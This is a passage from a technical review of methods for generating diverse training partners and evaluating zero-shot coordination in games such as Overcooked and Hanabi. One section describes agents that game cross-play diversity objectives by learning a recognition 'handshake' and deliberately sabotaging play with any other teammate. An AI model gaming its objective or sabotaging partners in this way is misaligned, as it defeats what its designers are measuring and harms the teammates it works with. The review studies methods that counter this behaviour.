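Fictitious Co-Play (FCP), which Strouse and colleagues proposed in 2021, relies on chance to make partners act differently. According to Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues, FCP runs self-play $S$ times with different random seeds and saves three versions, or checkpoints, of each agent.

$$\Pi_{\text{FCP}}=\bigcup_{s=1}^{S}\left\{\pi_s^{0},\ \pi_s^{1/2},\ \pi_s^{1}\right\}$$

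Here $\pi_s^{0}$ is the untrained agent, which acts at random, $\pi_s^{1/2}$ is the agent when it first reaches half its final score, and $\pi_s^{1}$ is the finished agent. Twelve runs would give 36 partners, the size of the FCP population in the comparison.

The seeds may produce different conventions, and the checkpoints add different levels of skill. A half-trained cook who wastes time or drops plates leads the cooperator into situations that a fully trained cook would avoid. But nothing stops all twelve runs from reaching the same strategy. In the kitchen where tomato soup takes longer, FCP would produce twelve skilled onion cooks, twelve mediocre ones and twelve that act at random.

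Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, reward differences directly. Their method, TrajeDi, compares trajectories, which are complete records of the states and actions in a game. It uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much a trajectory reveals about which partner produced it:

$$\text{JSD}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi_i}\left[\log\frac{\pi_i(h)}{\bar\pi(h)}\right]$$

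For a trajectory $h$, $\pi_i(h)$ is the product of the probabilities that partner $i$ gives to the actions in $h$, and $\bar\pi(h)$ is the average of that product over all $n$ partners. The result is 0 if all the partners play identically and $\log n$ if no two can produce the same trajectory. In the example kitchen, Partners 1 and 2 together would score $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Partners 1 and 3 would get the same score, although they do different jobs.

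A trivial difference can also raise the divergence to its maximum. Suppose two cooks never act at random and make the same choice in every situation except one, which comes up once in a 400-step game. They never produce the same trajectory, so their divergence is already $\log 2$ and the method has no reason to push them further apart. Lupu and colleagues therefore allow the comparison to focus on a short stretch of the game around each step $t$:

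$$\text{JSD}_\gamma=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{h\sim\pi_i}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\log\frac{p_{i,t}(h)}{\bar p_t(h)}\right],\qquad p_{i,t}(h)=\prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}$$

Here $\gamma$ controls how much actions far from step $t$ count; it does not discount rewards. With $\gamma=1$, every action counts fully and the formula gives the ordinary divergence. With $\gamma=0$, it compares one action at a time, and the two nearly identical cooks would score only $(\log 2)/400$, or about 0.002.

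TrajeDi trains the cooperator, $\pi_{\text{BR}}$, together with its partners. It maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[J(\pi_{\text{BR}},\pi_i)+J(\pi_i,\pi_i)\right]+J(\pi_{\text{BR}},\pi_{\text{BR}})+\alpha\,\text{JSD}_\gamma$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of the diversity term. The partners have to differ from one another and still score well with the same cooperator. Unless the cooperator can recognise its partner and adapt, this favours pairs like Partners 1 and 2, who differ but need much the same response.

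Lupu and colleagues tested TrajeDi in a game where one player picks a row of a ten-by-ten table and the other picks a column. The first two rows score 1 with the first column. Each of the other eight rows scores 1 only with a column of its own. The researchers trained 50 cooperators with TrajeDi populations of two partners, 50 with populations that had no diversity term, and 50 agents alone. All of them learned to score 1 in self-play. When the agents swapped partners, the TrajeDi cooperators still scored 1, while the others did only slightly better than chance.

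The TrajeDi runs agreed because only the first two rows let two different partners both score 1 with the same cooperator. This solves the narrow form of zero-shot coordination, in which both players use the same training method. It helps less with a stranger who has settled on the seventh row.

Maximum Entropy Population-based training (MEP), from Zhao and colleagues (2023), adds a bonus for actions that are unusual in the population. All the partners train in parallel by self-play, and each receives

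$$\tilde r(s,a)=r(s,a)-\alpha\log\bar\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $\bar\pi(a\mid s)$ is the average probability that the population gives to action $a$ in state $s$. If four of five cooks would certainly turn left and the fifth would certainly turn right, the bonus is $0.22\alpha$ for turning left and $1.61\alpha$ for turning right. On average, the bonus equals $\alpha$ times the entropy of the population's average policy, which splits into two parts:

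$$H(\bar\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i H(\pi_i)+\frac{1}{n}\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i\,\|\,\bar\pi)$$

MEP's diversity bonus is the entropy of the partners' average policy, which has two parts. The first rewards each partner for acting unpredictably, and the second rewards partners for acting differently from the average. Five cooks who each choose evenly among the same five actions have an average policy with entropy $\log 5$, and so do five cooks who each always repeat one action that no other cook uses. MAZE's diversity bonus contains only the second part, so it would give the first group nothing. MEP has to rely on the task reward to keep partners from becoming merely erratic.

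Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh (2023), in *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration*, built a small game, Blind Bandits, in which comparing actions fails to tell partners apart properly. Two players each choose left or right several times without seeing each other's choices. With three choices each, there are 64 possible sequences. Sixteen of them earn a prize S, which depends only on the first player's first choice and the second player's last. Only one sequence earns a different prize, G.

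Any two partners who aim for S are compatible, whatever their other four choices are. ADAP, a method that rewards partners for having different action probabilities, almost always produced two partners who aimed for S. These partners differed by ADAP's standard, but a cooperator trained with them would never learn to work with a partner who aims for G.

### Rewards for chosen events

Hidden-Utility Self-Play (HSP) makes partners want different things. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased*, which introduced the tomato kitchen, proposed it as a way to imitate people whose preferences go beyond the team's score. The designer lists events, such as picking up a plate or adding a tomato to a pot, and gives each partner a private reward:

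$$r_w(s,a)=\sum_k w_k\,e_k(s,a)$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 when event $k$ happens and 0 otherwise, and $w_k$ is a randomly chosen weight. A cook with a large positive weight for tomatoes learns to use them even when onion soup gives a higher reward. Its teammate trains for the ordinary reward, so it learns to work around the preference. HSP then keeps the partners whose event counts differ most.

This is closely related to choosing measures for an archive, since in both cases the designer decides which events matter. But HSP controls behaviour only indirectly. Two sets of weights may produce the same cook, and a very large weight for plates may produce one who just keeps picking up plates. A QD search looks for the best tomato cook by the team's own standard, while HSP finds a cook who maximises a private reward.

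Sarkar and colleagues object to randomised rewards because a designer must specify the range of possible rewards, which may be impractical in a complex game. The same objection applies to measures, which a designer must also specify.

### Partners that need different responses

If two partners can swap teammates without losing much, the cooperator has little reason to distinguish them. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, turn this into a training method called LIPO. It trains several teams at once, and each team $A$ tries to maximise

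$$J_{\text{SP}}(A)-\lambda\max_{B\neq A}J_{\text{XP}}(A,B)$$

where $J_{\text{SP}}$ is the team's own score, $J_{\text{XP}}$ is its score when it swaps members with team $B$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. Only the most compatible other team counts. If Partner 1 and its best response are already in the population and $\lambda$ is 0.5, adding Partner 2 with its best response is worth $10-0.5\times 9=5.5$. Adding Partner 3 is worth $10-0.5\times 1=9.5$, so LIPO favours the cook with a different job.

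Charakorn and colleagues prove that incompatible policies cannot be similar, because swapping two partners that behave almost identically would barely change the score. But partners can behave very differently and still be compatible. To capture some of that variety, their method, LIPO, also gives each policy a random input and rewards it for acting in ways that reveal the input. In a game where two agents meet at one of several landmarks, this led each team to take more varied routes to its landmark.

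LIPO's main strength is finding solutions that score lower than the best one. In an Overcooked kitchen with several recipes, a single run produced eight teams. Two preferred tomato and carrot salad, two preferred chopped lettuce, and others preferred dishes such as tomato and lettuce salad or plain chopped onion. Teams that prefer the same dish may be duplicates, or they may make it in incompatible ways.

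Rahman, Fosong and colleagues (2023), in *Generating Teammates for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents via Best-Response Diversity*, propose a similar method, BRDiv. It trains each partner together with a response meant specifically for that partner. If $J_{ij}$ is the score of response $i$ with partner $j$, BRDiv maximises

$$\sum_i J_{ii}+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}\left[(J_{ii}-J_{ji})+(J_{ii}-J_{ij})\right]$$

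Each difference in brackets is what the team loses when partner $i$ gets the wrong response or response $i$ gets the wrong partner. Each intended pair's score appears in many of these differences, so BRDiv puts more weight on competence than LIPO does. Cooperators trained with BRDiv populations did better with unseen, near-optimal teammates than those trained with populations from earlier methods.

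Both objectives can reward duplicates when good partners are partly compatible. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) gives an example in which two agents walk to the corners of a grid and their score depends on which corners they reach.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 0 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 |
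| D | 6 | 6 | 0 | 8 |

A cooperator needs to learn all four corners, because the best response to each partner is to go to that partner's corner. The next table compares a population with one partner per corner to one with two partners for corner A and two for corner B.

| Population | Intended pairs, total | Mismatched pairs, total | LIPO | BRDiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D | 36 | 48 | $36-48\alpha$ | $36+120\alpha$ |
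| A, A, B, B | 40 | 40 | $40-40\alpha$ | $40+160\alpha$ |

The population with duplicates scores higher on both objectives for every positive $\alpha$. Partners who go to C or D have a lower top score than the others and are penalised for being partly compatible with A and B.

For LIPO, the result depends on how the penalty is calculated. Rahman, Cui and Stone add up all the mismatched scores, whereas Charakorn and colleagues' own formula subtracts only the highest. Under that formula, if the population already has partners for A, B and C, a partner for D is worth $8-6\lambda$ and a second partner for A is worth $10-10\lambda$, so the partner for D is worth more once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.5. But in Rahman, Cui and Stone's experiments, large penalty weights made LIPO produce partners who scored badly even with their intended teammates.

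Their own method, L-BRDiv, aims for the minimum coverage set. This is a set of responses that includes a best response to every possible partner and would no longer do so if any member were removed. The full set is usually too large to calculate, so L-BRDiv looks for $K$ of its members by solving

$$\max\sum_{i=1}^{K}J_{ii}\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad J_{ii}\ge J_{ji}+\tau\ \text{ and }\ J_{ii}\ge J_{ij}+\tau\ \text{ for all }j\neq i$$

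Each intended pair must score higher than every mismatched pair involving either member, by at least the tolerance $\tau$. Once it does, lowering the mismatched pairs' scores brings no further benefit. With $\tau=0.5$, the four corners satisfy the conditions because 8 is more than $6+0.5$. Two copies of A fail them because 10 is less than $10+0.5$.

The number of different partners in the example kitchen also depends on the tolerance. If the tolerance is one soup, Partners 1 and 2 just qualify as different, because $10\ge 9+1$, but if it is two soups, they are duplicates.

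L-BRDiv gives each condition its own adjustable weight, a Lagrange multiplier. The weight grows while the population breaks the condition and shrinks towards zero once the population meets it, so the researcher doesn't have to find one fixed weight that suits every pair. In the corner game, L-BRDiv was the only method to find all four corners. In a foraging game with six possible orders for collecting three objects, it found five orders in three of four runs and four in the other, more than LIPO or BRDiv. Cooperators trained with its populations scored significantly higher with unseen partners in three of four games. In the fourth, where mismatched pairs always scored zero, BRDiv was slightly ahead.

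These tests were somewhat easier for L-BRDiv because the researchers set $K$ to the exact number of responses to be found, which was 4 in the corner game and 6 in the foraging game. In most games, nobody knows that number in advance.

A low cross-play score also doesn't show why a pair failed. Gessler and colleagues found that much of the cross-play gap in some Overcooked kitchens comes from unfamiliar states. Two partners could therefore count as incompatible just because one leaves plates where the other's teammate has never seen them, even though a little more practice would make them compatible.

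### Partners that sabotage strangers

When training rewards low cross-play scores, a partner can earn the reward without learning a new strategy. It can copy an existing one, learn to recognise its own teammate, and deliberately fail with anyone else. Sarkar and colleagues call the recognition signal a handshake. In their Overcooked example, a cook puts a plate in a strange place at the start of the game, and its usual teammate picks it up. If the plate stays there, the cook can tell that it has a different teammate and sabotages the game.

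The handshake barely lowers a partner's score with its own teammate. Suppose a copy of Partner 1 uses one and delivers 9.9 soups on average with its own teammate instead of 10, but none with any other teammate. The table compares this copy with the two other possible additions to a population that already contains Partner 1. The middle columns use a cross-play weight of 0.5.

| Candidate | Own score | Cross-play score | Own − 0.5 × cross-play | Mixed-play score | Total with mixed-play |
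|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 2 | 10 | 9 | 5.5 | 5 | 10.5 |
| Partner 3 | 10 | 1 | 9.5 | 5 | 14.5 |
| Saboteur | 9.9 | 0 | 9.9 | 1 | 10.9 |

If we ignore the last two columns, the saboteur appears more different than even Partner 3, who does a different job. A population of saboteurs would have high self-play scores and low cross-play scores, so it would look extremely diverse by those measures, even though every member might use the same strategy after the handshake.

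Charakorn and colleagues acknowledge this problem but do not remove it. In a poster on LIPO, they write that its agents have an incentive to act adversarially towards agents that behave differently, and may be unsuitable for direct use with people. They expect a cooperator trained with such agents to become more accommodating, since it can score only by going along with how each partner plays. Rahman, Cui and Stone go further and argue that a general method should not rule out saboteurs, because a real teammate might behave that way. They concede that saboteurs are hard to learn from, because the cooperator earns a reward only if it happens to perform the right handshake while exploring.

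Sarkar and colleagues' method, CoMeDi, makes sabotage costly. It trains partners one at a time, starting with ordinary self-play, and keeps the earlier ones fixed. *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) notes that this is more stable than LIPO's approach of training all the agents at once. Each new partner $\pi$ maximises

$$J(\pi,\pi)-\alpha J(\pi,\pi^*)+\beta J_M(\pi,\pi^*)$$

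where $\pi^*$ is the earlier partner most compatible with it. The last term is the score in mixed-play, which has two phases. Until a randomly chosen step, each player's action comes at random from either the new policy or the earlier one, and the rewards don't count. From then on, the new policy controls both players and tries to score as much as it can.

The new partner may therefore find an untouched plate on the counter even when it is playing with itself. If it sabotages the game whenever a handshake fails, it loses reward in the second phase. The last two columns of the table show the effect with $\beta=1$, assuming that honest partners deliver five soups in the second phase, about half a normal game's total, and that the saboteur delivers one. Partner 3 then scores well above the others.

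Sarkar and colleagues tested this in Balance Beam, a two-step game in which two players stand on a line of five spaces. Both must move at each step, and they score by landing on the same space, with a perfect score of 2. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so no honest player would do it. They first trained one partner by self-play, and it learned to favour moving right. They then trained a second partner with different mixed-play weights.

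| Mixed-play weight $\beta$ | Self-play | Cross-play with first partner | Cross-play games with a step off the line | Score with a hand-written left-leaning player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.616 | −0.392 | 16% | 1.128 |
| 0.25 | 1.808 | 0.096 | 0% | 1.272 |
| 0.5 | 2.000 | 0.200 | 0% | 1.384 |
| 1 | 1.904 | 0.632 | 0% | 1.232 |

Without mixed-play, the second partner had the lowest cross-play score and looked the most diverse, partly because it deliberately left the line. A mixed-play weight of 0.5 produced a perfect partner that also worked best with the left-leaning player. At a weight of 1, the second partner played exactly like the first in 24% of cross-play games, so too much mixed-play can undo the diversity.

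CoMeDi also did well with people. The researchers generated eight partners for Overcooked and trained a cooperator to play well with itself while imitating recorded games by all eight. In Coordination Ring, 25 people averaged 3.68 with this cooperator, 2.48 with one based on the same method without mixed-play, 2.24 with one based on ADAP, and 2.08 with a self-play agent. The average with an expert human partner was 3.25.

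Part of that lead may come from more competent partners. In Coordination Ring, the weakest of CoMeDi's eight partners delivered 4.92 dishes in self-play. The weakest partner trained without mixed-play delivered 2.75, and the weakest from ADAP delivered none. Mixed-play also has agents practice from unusual states, much like the varied starting points that raised cross-play scores in Gessler and colleagues' experiment.

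The study gives some idea of how many of these conventions people use. A classifier matched 2,349 of 5,000 recorded moments to one of the eight partners with more than 50% confidence. Half of those moments matched the first partner, which came from ordinary self-play, and a quarter matched the third. Three partners matched none. Testing for incompatibility can reveal which strategies need different responses, but not which ones people are likely to use.

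In Hanabi, Cui and colleagues prevent sabotage with ADVERSITY, a method that uses the game's hidden cards. It trains a new agent whose conventions clash with those of an existing agent, the "repulser". ADVERSITY builds on off-belief learning. At every training step, off-belief learning samples a possible arrangement of the hidden cards, based on what the agent has seen so far and a fixed assumption about what policy chose the earlier moves. If it assumes that those moves were random, for example, a hint reveals only its literal content and the agent can't develop arbitrary codes.

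ADVERSITY changes that assumption at random. With probability $\lambda$, it samples the hidden cards as if the repulser had made all the earlier moves, lets the repulser make the next one, and reverses the sign of the reward. Otherwise, the agent plays with itself for the normal reward. The agent learns from the target

$$w\,(r'_t+\gamma r'_{t+1})+\gamma^2V(h'_{t+2})$$

where $r'$ and $h'$ are the rewards and the later history in the sampled game, and $V$ is the predicted value of the rest of it. The sign $w$ is −1 when the repulser is the partner and +1 otherwise. Any sequence of moves can come before either case, so the agent has no way to tell which partner it has. It can lower the repulser's score only by choosing moves that the repulser would misread and it would not.

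Training runs through seven levels, each of which uses the level below to interpret earlier moves. $\lambda$ starts at 0.25 and falls to zero, so training in the final levels focuses on playing well. Cui and colleagues compared ADVERSITY with a simplified version of LIPO that reverses the reward for whole games. They counted a sabotage whenever an agent played a card that the hints it had received showed to be unplayable.

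| Repulser | Score with repulser: simplified LIPO | ADVERSITY | Sabotages per game: simplified LIPO | ADVERSITY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers rank hints | 0.00 | 1.94 | 2.36 | 0.06 |
| Prefers colour hints | 0.01 | 2.98 | 1.14 | 0.10 |
| Imitates human games | 0.00 | 7.48 | 2.17 | 0.05 |
| Off-belief learning | 0.00 | 9.07 | 2.04 | 0.09 |

Simplified LIPO and ADVERSITY both produced agents that averaged about 24 points in self-play. The simplified LIPO agents scored close to zero with nearly every other agent, including ones they had never trained against. They seem to have learned to sabotage games with any unfamiliar partner. ADVERSITY's agents did much better with some partners than with others. One of them, trained against an agent that prefers rank hints, scored 2.21 with that agent but about 20 with the agent that prefers colour hints. Its sabotage rate was also close to the ordinary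 rate of mistakes and risky plays.

The simplified LIPO agents would rank as more diverse if judged by cross-play score alone. ADVERSITY's agents score higher because they fail through misunderstanding rather than sabotage, and misunderstandings are more useful to learn from. But the method requires players to take turns and see each other's actions, and it needs hidden information to reinterpret. It would not work in standard Overcooked, where both cooks move at once and see everything. It also takes a lot of compute, and Cui and colleagues trained only three new agents for each of four repulsers.

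A more recent approach, from *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (Lauffer, Shah and colleagues, 2025), works in both kinds of game. It requires every partner to remain rational, meaning its policy must be the best response to some possible teammate.

### What chosen measures offer and cost

A QD search gives partners less incentive to sabotage their teammates, because the usual version never rewards a low score with anyone. It also tests each team separately, so a fuller archive doesn't increase the computation each test needs. By contrast, testing every pair among 36 partners takes 630 pairings, and among 1,000 partners it takes 499,500. A QD search still needs many tests, because it tries far more teams than it keeps. Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues tested 25,000 teams in each of their Overcooked searches.

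The archive is also easy to read. If its measures are onions added and plates picked up, an empty corner shows that the population has no cook who handles many plates and few onions. The researcher can search longer there, or conclude that such a cook can't score. A cross-play matrix shows which partners work badly together, but not how they behave or which behaviors are missing. Researchers can also control how partners vary. If they expect human teammates to differ in how much they carry, they can choose measures that capture that difference.

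The drawback is that someone has to know which variation matters. For Overcooked, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues chose three measures: onions taken from the dispenser, dishes taken from the dispenser, and ingredients put in the pot. They capped each count at 10 and divided it into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. These measures capture how much of each job gets done, but not where the cooks walk, who gives way in a corridor or which counter they use for passing. Because of the cap, a partner that puts 10 ingredients in the pot also counts the same on that measure as one that puts in 30.

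More measures would capture some of this, but they would also multiply the number of cells, and some of the new measures might add distinctions that don't matter to a teammate, like which direction Partners 1 and 2 walk.

People can supply the measures indirectly by judging which behaviours look alike. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, show a person three solutions and ask which of the last two is more like the first. A neural network then learns to place each solution at a point $z$ so that the distances match the answers. For a first solution $a$, a more similar one $b$ and a less similar one $c$, it minimises

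$$\max\left(0,\ \lVert z_a-z_b\rVert-\lVert z_a-z_c\rVert+\text{margin}\right)$$

The penalty is zero when $c$ is further from $a$ than $b$ is by at least the margin. The coordinates of $z$ then serve as the archive's measures. In simulated robot tasks, where a program stood in for the human judges, the learned measures worked about as well as hand-made ones. In image generation, they helped produce more varied pictures.

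People would judge training partners by what they can see, which can be misleading. Two cooks who pass onions at opposite ends of a counter might look almost identical on video and still be incompatible, while Partners 1 and 2 might look like opposites. It might be better to ask the judges whether they would have to play differently with each cook, which they could answer more reliably after playing with both. Learned measures are also harder to interpret, since a coordinate of $z$ has no name like "onions added".

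A partner's measures could also be its scores with a few fixed cooperators. MAZE already describes partners this way, although its archive has no grid. In the example kitchen, if the cooperators were the best responses to Partners 1 and 3, the scores would be (10, 1) for Partner 1, (9, 1) for Partner 2 and (1, 10) for Partner 3. With cells a few soups wide, the archive would group the two onion cooks and keep the server separate, and nobody would have to choose which events to count. But the archive would also have a cell for partners that score zero with both cooperators, and saboteurs that score well with their own teammates would fill it.

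## How is cooperation with unseen partners measured?

A score with held-out partners depends heavily on who the partners are, as in the 2018 Hanabi competition, and changing them can even reverse a ranking. In a comparison of nine training methods for Hanabi, agents trained by off-belief learning scored highest when paired with one another, averaging 24.2 points, but lowest when paired with agents trained by other methods, averaging 5.2.

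### Partners from the same method and from other methods

These scores come from Lucas and Allen (2022), in *Any-Play*. Cross-play usually pairs agents from separate runs of one training method, which Lucas and Allen call intra-algorithm cross-play. They add inter-algorithm cross-play, which pairs agents from different methods. For a method $\alpha$ in a pool of methods $C$, the two scores are

$$J_{\text{intra}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i,\pi_j\sim\alpha}\left[J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\right],\qquad J_{\text{inter}}(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_i\sim\alpha,\ \pi_j\sim\beta,\ \beta\in C\setminus\alpha}\left[J(\pi_i,\pi_j)\right]$$

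where $\pi_i\sim\alpha$ means that agent $i$ comes from a training run of method $\alpha$.

Lucas and Allen collected 128 Hanabi agents from nine methods and played 2,500 games with every pairing. The table shows five of the methods. SAD is a self-play method, and SAD+AUX also learns to predict hidden information. Other-Play and Any-Play are each added to SAD+AUX here. Other-Play shuffles the names of the colours during training so that agents can't rely on arbitrary colour codes. Any-Play trains an agent with a partner that switches between many styles of play, and rewards both when the agent identifies its partner's style. The last column covers partners from three methods that were not designed for unfamiliar teammates.

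| Method | Self-play | Same method | Other methods | Methods not designed for strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.9 | 4.5 | 7.3 | – |
| SAD+AUX | 24.1 | 17.7 | 13.1 | 5.9 |
| Other-Play | 24.1 | 22.1 | 13.1 | 5.6 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.2 | 24.2 | 5.2 | 1.0 |
| Any-Play | 22.5 | 20.4 | 14.2 | 7.4 |

Other-Play raised SAD+AUX's score with partners trained by the same method by 4.4 points, but did not improve its score with partners trained by other methods. Separate runs of off-belief learning all arrive at nearly the same policy, so they cooperate almost perfectly with each other without learning to cooperate with other partners.

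Inter-algorithm scores are also limited because they depend on which agents are in the pool. Of the 104 agents that Lucas and Allen took from earlier work, 92 share one underlying method and 74 use SAD. The version of Any-Play they tested also builds on SAD. They doubt that this overlap raised Any-Play's score, since SAD agents cooperate badly even with one another, but they warn against comparing scores from different pools.

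The next table sets these two choices beside the other common ones, drawing on a comparison by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*.

| Test partners | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Separate runs of the same method | Cheap and easy to repeat | May share the cooperator's habits |
| Agents from other methods | Wider range of conventions | Score depends on the pool |
| Scripted agents | Known behaviour, including unusual roles | Slow to write for complex games |
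| Models trained on human play | Some human habits, in repeatable form | Need recorded games and may imitate people poorly |
| People | Often the partners that matter in the end | Expensive and hard to repeat |

People may dislike an agent that has a good cross-play score. Lucas and Allen cite an experiment by Siu and colleagues in which Hanabi players reacted badly to an agent with one of the best same-method scores and strongly preferred a different AI teammate.

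### ZSC-Eval

Wang and colleagues built a toolkit, ZSC-Eval, that generates test partners automatically. It first trains agents in pairs. One agent in each pair receives the game's reward plus random bonuses or penalties for certain events, much as in Hidden-Utility Self-Play. In Overcooked, taking an onion from the dispenser can earn −20, 0 or 10, and at most three events carry a bonus or penalty at once. Including the game's reward discourages sabotage. The other agent receives only the game's reward, so it learns to score as well as it can with this partner, which makes it an approximate best response. The toolkit generates up to 194 candidate partners and drops any that can't deliver a soup even with their best response.

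Many candidates need much the same response, so the second step selects a varied subset. For each candidate $i$, the toolkit counts how often its best response performs each event and puts the counts in a list, $\theta_i$. It then looks for the subset with the highest best-response diversity:

$$\text{BR-Div}=\det(K),\qquad K_{ij}=\theta_i\cdot\theta_j$$

Suppose the lists record two events, adding onions and serving soup, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two partners who both fetch onions each need a teammate who serves, so both best responses have the list (0, 1). Every entry of $K$ is then 1 and the determinant is 0. If a partner who serves replaces one of them, the best response to that partner has the list (1, 0) and the determinant rises to 1. The determinant is also 0 when the subset has more partners than the list has events, so the number of events chosen limits how many partners this method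 can usefully select.

For each selected partner, the toolkit adds an earlier version that scores about half as much with the same best response. This gives 20 or 30 test partners per kitchen.

The last step compares the cooperator's score with each partner to the best response's score with the same partner. The measure is best-response proximity:

$$\text{BR-Prox}(\pi)=\operatorname*{IQM}_{i}\ \frac{J(\pi,\pi_i)}{J(\text{BR}_i,\pi_i)}$$

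The interquartile mean (IQM) ignores the lowest and highest quarters of the results and averages the rest. For example, a cooperator might score as follows with four partners.

| Partner | Cooperator's score | Best response's score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 | 200 | 0.90 |
| B | 60 | 80 | 0.75 |
| C | 120 | 200 | 0.60 |
| D | 0 | 160 | 0 |

The cooperator earns twice as much with C as with B, but it comes closer to the best possible return with B. Its BR-Prox is 0.675, the average of 0.75 and 0.60. The plain average of all four ratios is 0.56.

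The BR-Prox ratio also makes scores from hard tasks easier to interpret. In a football scenario where three attackers face a defender and a goalkeeper, a cooperator trained with TrajeDi averaged 0.40 goals. Its BR-Prox was 0.81, so even the best responses scored in only about half of the attempts.

### The human check

Wang and colleagues tested whether the toolkit ranks training methods in the same order as games with people do. They collected valid results from 145 people, each of whom played one 400-step game with each of seven agents in two kitchens. They then ranked five of the training methods by their scores with people and used rank correlation to compare this order with the orders from three kinds of artificial partner. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and −1 means the reverse.

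| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Model of human play | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 |

ZSC-Eval did best overall, although in Coordination Ring it produced the same order as the model of human play. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.90. All the tests put self-play last, which makes them look more alike than they are. When self-play is left out of the ranking, the correlation for the test with self-play partners in Counter Circuit falls from 0.10 to −0.80, because among the other four methods, that test ranked the one that did best with people last and the one that did worst with people first.

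The wider benchmark covered nine kitchens. The methods scored similarly in Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, but differed more when kitchens had more recipes or required the cooks to share more resources. Cooperators came closer to the best possible score with mediocre partners than with expert ones. Wang and colleagues suspect that current training populations contain too few varied experts.

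### JaxAHT

*JaxAHT* (September 2026) is a toolkit that combines several kinds of test partner for Overcooked, Hanabi and Level-Based Foraging, in which agents collect food on a grid. Some partners are scripted, such as an Overcooked agent that only handles onions and another that only plates and delivers soup. Others come from self-play, BRDiv, L-BRDiv and CoMeDi. The Overcooked and foraging sets also include agents based on human play. For foraging, the developers recorded 1,299 games by 180 people.

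The partners' quality was checked by training a best response to each one. Since a partner sometimes scores higher with a response trained for a different partner, every response was tested with every partner, and each partner's highest score was recorded. That score was close to perfect for some partners and much lower for others.

The same games show whether the partners need different responses. Most partners did best with their own response, but some responses worked well with several partners, especially those trained by self-play. A low score with another partner's response could mean only that the response is fragile, so the developers also trained a neural network to identify a partner and its best response from a record of their play. When they mapped the network's internal representations of the games, different pairs occupied largely separate regions. This is weaker evidence of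 different conventions, because the network could also tell pairs apart by habits that make no difference to a teammate.

The developers then compared training methods on five tasks, giving comparable methods equal amounts of training and tuning each method separately. FCP, CoMeDi and ROTATE were the strongest overall, though no method was best on every task. ROTATE repeatedly generates partners with whom the current cooperator scores far below the best possible. FCP and TrajeDi did surprisingly well, given that later methods were designed to fix their weaknesses. The developers suggest that earlier comparisons controlled computation less carefully.

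They also tested cooperators that build an explicit model of their partner. These did better in Overcooked, where a cook needs to take whichever job its partner leaves, but gained little or nothing in foraging and did much worse in a small version of Hanabi.

The benchmark showed that scores like BR-Prox can be too high when the best response used for comparison is not the best possible. Some cooperators outscored the best response that the developers had trained for a particular partner, probably because practice with varied partners had taught them strategies that are hard to discover with that partner alone. If the best possible score is 200 but the trained response reaches only 160, a cooperator that scores 160 gets a ratio of 1 instead of 0.8. The developers raised their estimates of the best possible score to the highest score any agent had achieved, but these could still be too low.

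### Test partners that resemble the training partners

A test can favour a method that produces its training partners in a similar way to the test partners. In ZSC-Eval's benchmark, Hidden-Utility Self-Play came first in 48% of the comparisons, more than any other method. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it builds its training population in much the same way as they build their test set. The resemblance probably helped, but it can't explain the whole lead, since Hidden-Utility Self-Play also came first with human partners in Counter Circuit. In Coordination Ring, it came third with human partners and second in ZSC-Eval.

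JaxAHT has a similar overlap, because CoMeDi, BRDiv and L-BRDiv each supply some of the test partners and also compete in the benchmark. The developers tuned the methods with separate partners, but these came from the same three methods and self-play. BRDiv and L-BRDiv were not among the strongest methods, so supplying test partners doesn't guarantee a good result.

Writing the partners by hand doesn't necessarily remove the bias. *ConventionPlay* (2026) tests its cooperator with scripted partners that follow conventions observed in the training population. This test can show whether the cooperator identifies a partner's convention, but not how it copes with a new one.

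In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) compare sources of partners using a spacecraft-landing game in which one player fires the main engine and the other steers. To make the comparison fairer, they give each method a training pool of about the same size and test with 50 other partners per method. Their own training partners have human-like reaction times and overlook small changes in speed and angle. In preliminary results, cooperators trained with these partners matched the best alternatives and were the only ones whose performance didn't depend on how their test partners had been made. The researchers plan to compare their cross-play rankings with results from people.

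### Average and worst-case scores

A high average can hide complete failure with some partners. When Gessler and colleagues' self-play agents swapped partners in Counter Circuit, some pairs scored about as well as agents did with copies of themselves, but others scored zero. Among agents trained from varied starting points, no pair failed completely.

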